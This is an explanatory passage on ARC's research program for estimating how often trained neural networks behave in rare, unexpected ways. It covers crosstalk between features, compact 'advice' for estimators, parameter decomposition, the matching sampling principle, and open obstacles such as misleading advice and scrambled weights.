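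The crosstalk on a feature is then 0.01 times the number of other active features, plus the crosstalk from the random parts.

| Source of the crosstalk | True variance | Noise model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared direction | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Random parts | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.11 |

Almost all the effect of the correlation comes through u, since the contributions from the random parts nearly cancel.

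The difference is much larger for rare events. Suppose the network fails when the crosstalk exceeds 2.5. A Gaussian with the correct mean of 1 and the noise model's variance gives a failure probability of about 2 in a million. The crosstalk averages 1.5 on dense inputs and 0.5 on sparse ones, and an estimate that treats the two kinds separately gives about 0.3%, more than a thousand times higher. This estimate still presumes independence within each kind of input, where it holds.

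In general, this description takes 1,000 numbers for u and one number for each feature's component along u, whereas the layer has 50 million pairs of features. The description would not be enough if training had also matched the remainder to the inputs. In the earlier layer of 500 feature pairs with opposite overlaps, no shared direction explains why the crosstalk cancels. Treating each of those pairs as one feature would explain the cancellation just as briefly, but someone has to find the pairs first.

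Theory supports the approach in a few settings. Moniri and colleagues described a layer trained with one large gradient step as the untrained layer plus a few structured terms. ARC has a partial result for a different problem, estimating how often a random input has a nonnegative inner product with all of k given directions. Its estimator, which builds a polynomial approximation one direction at a time, works for independent random directions. ARC believes that, apart from some details, it has also solved the case where the directions have a common mean and extra variance along that mean. It has no general solution for directions with an arbitrary covariance and leaves learned directions as an open question.

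### Compression as advice

ARC has suggested a general version of this idea, in which the advice would describe a structured probability distribution that the network's weights could be a typical sample from. An estimator could then treat the trained network as an average case for that distribution, much as cumulant propagation treats a network with independent Gaussian weights.

In the example above, the advice would consist of u, the coefficient 0.1 and the fact that the r_j are random. That is about 1,000 numbers for a layer with ten million weights. The advice would leave out the particular values of the r_j, which the estimator can still read from the weights.

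ARC relates this to two measures from the theory of computation. The Kolmogorov complexity of a list is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a random list has very high complexity even though it has little structure. Sophistication counts only the part of the program that specifies a set in which the list is typical, so it is low for a random list.

A short description can also be too slow to use. AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, has no training set, so a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed can reproduce its weights exactly. But running that program means repeating the training. ARC tentatively suggests supplying a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

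The advice would also have to describe matrices jointly. Suppose one matrix writes features into a layer by a random rotation and the next reads them with the inverse rotation. Each matrix alone is a typical random rotation, but their product is the identity, so the readouts contain no crosstalk. Describing each matrix separately would miss this, but stating that the second is the inverse of the first is enough to capture it.

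ARC does not think the proposal works quite as stated. Its counterexample is a network that first applies a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) to its own weights. The weights could look random even though the function's output was highly structured. If later layers used that output to combine features, the features' crosstalk could cancel, and compressing the original weights would not reveal why. One would have to compress the output instead, and ARC does not give a general rule for choosing what to compress.

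### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition is a practical way to look for structure in trained weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced a version that splits a network into components, each with the same shape as the whole network. Gradient descent adjusts the components so that they add up to the original weights, a few of them reproduce the output on any one input, and each is simple, meaning it uses few directions in few layers. In a toy model of superposition, the method found one component for each feature. It needs a lot of memory, since a hundred components take a hundred times the memory of the network.

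*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) and its successor, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), use smaller pieces. Each piece belongs to one weight matrix and is the product of two vectors, so a piece of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix takes 2,000 numbers to describe. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. With 2,000 pieces, the description is four times as long as the matrix, so it does not compress the network. The description is short only for a particular input, because most of the pieces are unnecessary on that input.

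Both methods test whether pieces are unnecessary by removing them, wholly or partly, and checking that the output stays the same. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* randomly chooses what to remove, while Bushnaq and colleagues search for the most damaging combination.

This difference matters when errors can cancel. Suppose 1,000 supposedly unnecessary pieces each shift an output by 0.001, half of them up and half down. Removing all of them changes nothing, and removing a random half typically changes the output by about 0.016. Removing only those that shift it up lowers it by 0.5. Unlike an adversarial test, a random test relies on the same cancellation as the noise model.

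Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Many of the pieces they found in attention layers spread across several attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens. They also used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. For each matrix, an extra component holds whatever the pieces leave out. This component resembles the random remainder in the shared-direction example. Turning a decomposition that reproduces outputs on individual inputs into an estimator would also require calculating how often the pieces act together and determining whether the remainder can safely be treated as a random draw.

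### The matching sampling principle

A compact description may be true but too incomplete to help. ARC's matching sampling principle sets a standard for how good an estimate the right advice should make possible. It is the conjecture that every network architecture has an estimator that can match random sampling for any weights, given some piece of advice that can depend on the weights but is no longer than a constant multiple of the list of them. To match N samples, the estimator can take at most about as long as N runs of the network, and its mean squared error must be no larger than the variance of the output divided by N. The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term that ARC has not formally defined.

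In this form, the advice could contain the answer itself. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, called the context, and requires the estimator to be accurate on average over random contexts. In a crosstalk problem, the context could specify which feature to read and which threshold to apply. Advice containing the answer for one feature and threshold would then be of little use.

The principle is only that suitable advice exists. A second form, which ARC calls "train and explain", is that an algorithm can also find it. For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that produces the advice in about the same time. The explaining algorithm receives the same random seed, so it can follow every step of training. The accuracy requirement is now an average over training runs as well as contexts. If the explaining algorithm took exactly as long as training, running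 both would take twice the compute of training alone, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

ARC does not require the estimator to be able to check the advice, because training can select weights for luck as well as structure. Suppose a training algorithm draws a million random layers and keeps the one with the least crosstalk on some feature. That layer's crosstalk might be almost five standard deviations below average without any pattern in the weights to explain it. An algorithm with access to the selection process can record that the selection happened, but the finished weights contain no proof of it. If the estimator had to verify such claims, ARC would multiply its allowed time by the number of parameters. The estimator would then get 432 times as long for the 432-parameter network in AlgZoo, but ARC does not expect the extra computation to be feasible for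 a large model.

### A network with a trained second layer

ARC's first serious attempt to estimate the average output of a trained network used a network with one very wide hidden layer. The first-layer weights are random, training adjusts only the second layer, and the inputs are Gaussian. The network multiplies each hidden neuron's value by its trained weight, adds the results to get a number f, and applies a final nonlinear function to f. Knowing the cumulants of f is enough to estimate the average output.

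With random second-layer weights, f is close to Gaussian, and the low-order cumulants are enough. Trained weights can make the low-degree parts of the neurons cancel and a high-degree part add up. For example, training might make f close to x_1 x_2 x_3 x_4, the product of four independent standard Gaussian inputs. This product has mean 0 and variance 1, but its fourth cumulant is 78, whereas a Gaussian's is zero. If the final function is a ReLU, the true average output is about 0.20, but an estimator that kept only the mean and variance would give 0.40. Cumulant propagation drops the high-order cumulants, so ARC does not expect it to work here.

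ARC proposes a set of tables, or tensors, as the advice. It approximates f by a polynomial in the inputs, written in terms of Hermite polynomials. The degree-d coefficients fill a table with d indices, one for each input involved. With 100 inputs, the degree-2 table has 10,000 entries and the degree-4 table has 100 million. A hidden layer of a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs, so the degree-2 table is a compact summary of how those neurons combine.

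The cumulants of f follow from the tables by multiplying copies together and summing over matching indices. If f has only a degree-2 part, with a symmetric table B, the r-th cumulant for r ≥ 2 is

κ_r(f) = 2^(r−1) (r − 1)! tr(B^r),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. For f = x_1 x_2, the table has two nonzero entries of 1/2. The formula gives a variance of 1 and a fourth cumulant of 6, which are the correct values. No list of neuron pairs enters the calculation.

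According to ARC, the advice has room for all the necessary tables if the number of samples to match is smaller than the number of hidden neurons. ARC also believes that an algorithm can learn the tables alongside training. This is plausible because f is a weighted sum of the neurons, so one can directly calculate how each change to the second-layer weights changes the coefficients.

Computing an estimate from the tables is harder. With several degrees present, each cumulant is an infinite sum over all the ways of joining tables. The estimator has enough time to approximate this sum by brute force if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, but for a smaller, still large hidden layer it needs faster ways to multiply the tables and a way to recognise which terms it can ignore. ARC reported substantial progress on this but no complete solution, and noted that the finished algorithm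 might be slower than sampling in practice.

ARC's later results do not close this gap. The wide-network algorithm relies on random weights, and so does the contest that ARC has launched with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve on it. ARC still says it suspects that advice updated after every gradient step can work for trained networks.

### Can anyone find the advice?

An explanation may exist but be much harder to find than the behavior it explains. In *Returning to ARC*, the group's returning executive director considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that the explanation is not much harder to find than the phenomenon. The argument that it might not be much harder is that mathematicians have discovered thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have reliably explained them by hand, so gradient descent might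 also be able to explain the behaviors it finds.

That record may be a poor guide, because mathematicians tend to work on patterns simple enough for a person to notice. Training selects weights for low loss, whether or not anyone could explain them. Overall, the director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. According to the post, if the approach fails, there is a significant chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

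A search for explanations also needs a stopping point. "Christmas" and "December" occur together in text because of the calendar, which no analysis of a network's weights will explain, so the estimator should accept this correlation as a fact about the data. But if it could accept any regularity this way, it could also accept "the network behaves well when asked to", and would then explain nothing about the network. ARC would allow samples to describe the data but not the network. *Returning to ARC* lists making this separation work for models trained on real data as a goal not yet reached.

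A search for advice that minimises average error will record common correlations first. In the earlier example with overlaps of 0.4 and −0.4, it might never account for the rare inputs on which feature 2 occurs alone. The matching sampling principle eases this problem by allowing the advice to be about as long as the list of weights and by requiring accuracy on random questions, so nobody has to rank the structures in advance. But ARC expects good answers only to questions that no adversary has chosen. Advice that works well on average could still give a poor answer to a specific question, such as the probability of a catastrophe.

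### Combining proofs with statistics

One framework might not be able to handle both exact and statistical reasons. Number theorists use independence to guess how many twin primes there are and logic to correct the guess, but the two kinds of argument could be useful together without a common theory behind them.

The case for a common framework is stronger when we want all the reasons a network might behave surprisingly. Crosstalk might vanish in one layer because of an algebraic identity and be small in another because many unrelated terms nearly cancel. The pseudo-inverse memory needs both kinds of argument for the same matrix. A short proof shows that the 500 stored patterns are stable, and a statistical argument describes the other states. An estimator that used only one kind would be wrong about part of the network's behavior.

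A fully general version is still unlikely to succeed. For any given formal system, there are true mathematical statements that it cannot prove, so a network could behave in a certain way for a reason the system cannot establish. ARC could avoid such cases by restricting the claim to networks that realistic training produces, but it would then need to say which networks those are.

### True statements that mislead

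Advice can mislead even if every statement in it is correct. Suppose a thousand crosstalk terms have equal variance, and half the pairs have a correlation of 0.01 and the other half −0.01. The correlations cancel, so the noise model gives the right variance for the sum. Advice that lists only the positive correlations makes the estimate about six times too large. Advice that lists only the negative ones makes it negative, which is an obvious error because a variance can't be negative. But advice that lists only a tenth of the negative correlations gives about half the true variance, and that error is harder to notice because the estimate is plausible.

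Reporting totals instead of pairs removes much of this freedom, because a total includes correlations of both signs. The train-and-explain form gives some further protection, because an explaining algorithm that consistently left out correlations of one sign would produce inaccurate estimates over many training runs and so fail the requirement. This does not help someone who receives a single piece of advice from an unknown source.

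### Scrambled weights

Scrambling could make a finished network's weights unreadable. Every method that starts from those weights, including compression and parameter decomposition, would then fail, so ARC wants to build the advice during training.

The train-and-explain form covers even this case in principle. Suppose the training algorithm trains an ordinary network and then scrambles it. The explaining algorithm receives the same random seed, so it can reconstruct the original network and the scrambling key. It can then base its advice on the original network.

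The explaining algorithm therefore needs access to the training process, but a model may come as finished weights, without a seed or training record. Access would also be of little help if the structure was hard to recognise from the start, for example because the network learned it by imitating a scrambled network. ARC suspects that watching a network form is closely related to finding a short description of how to produce it, but says it does not yet fully understand the connection.
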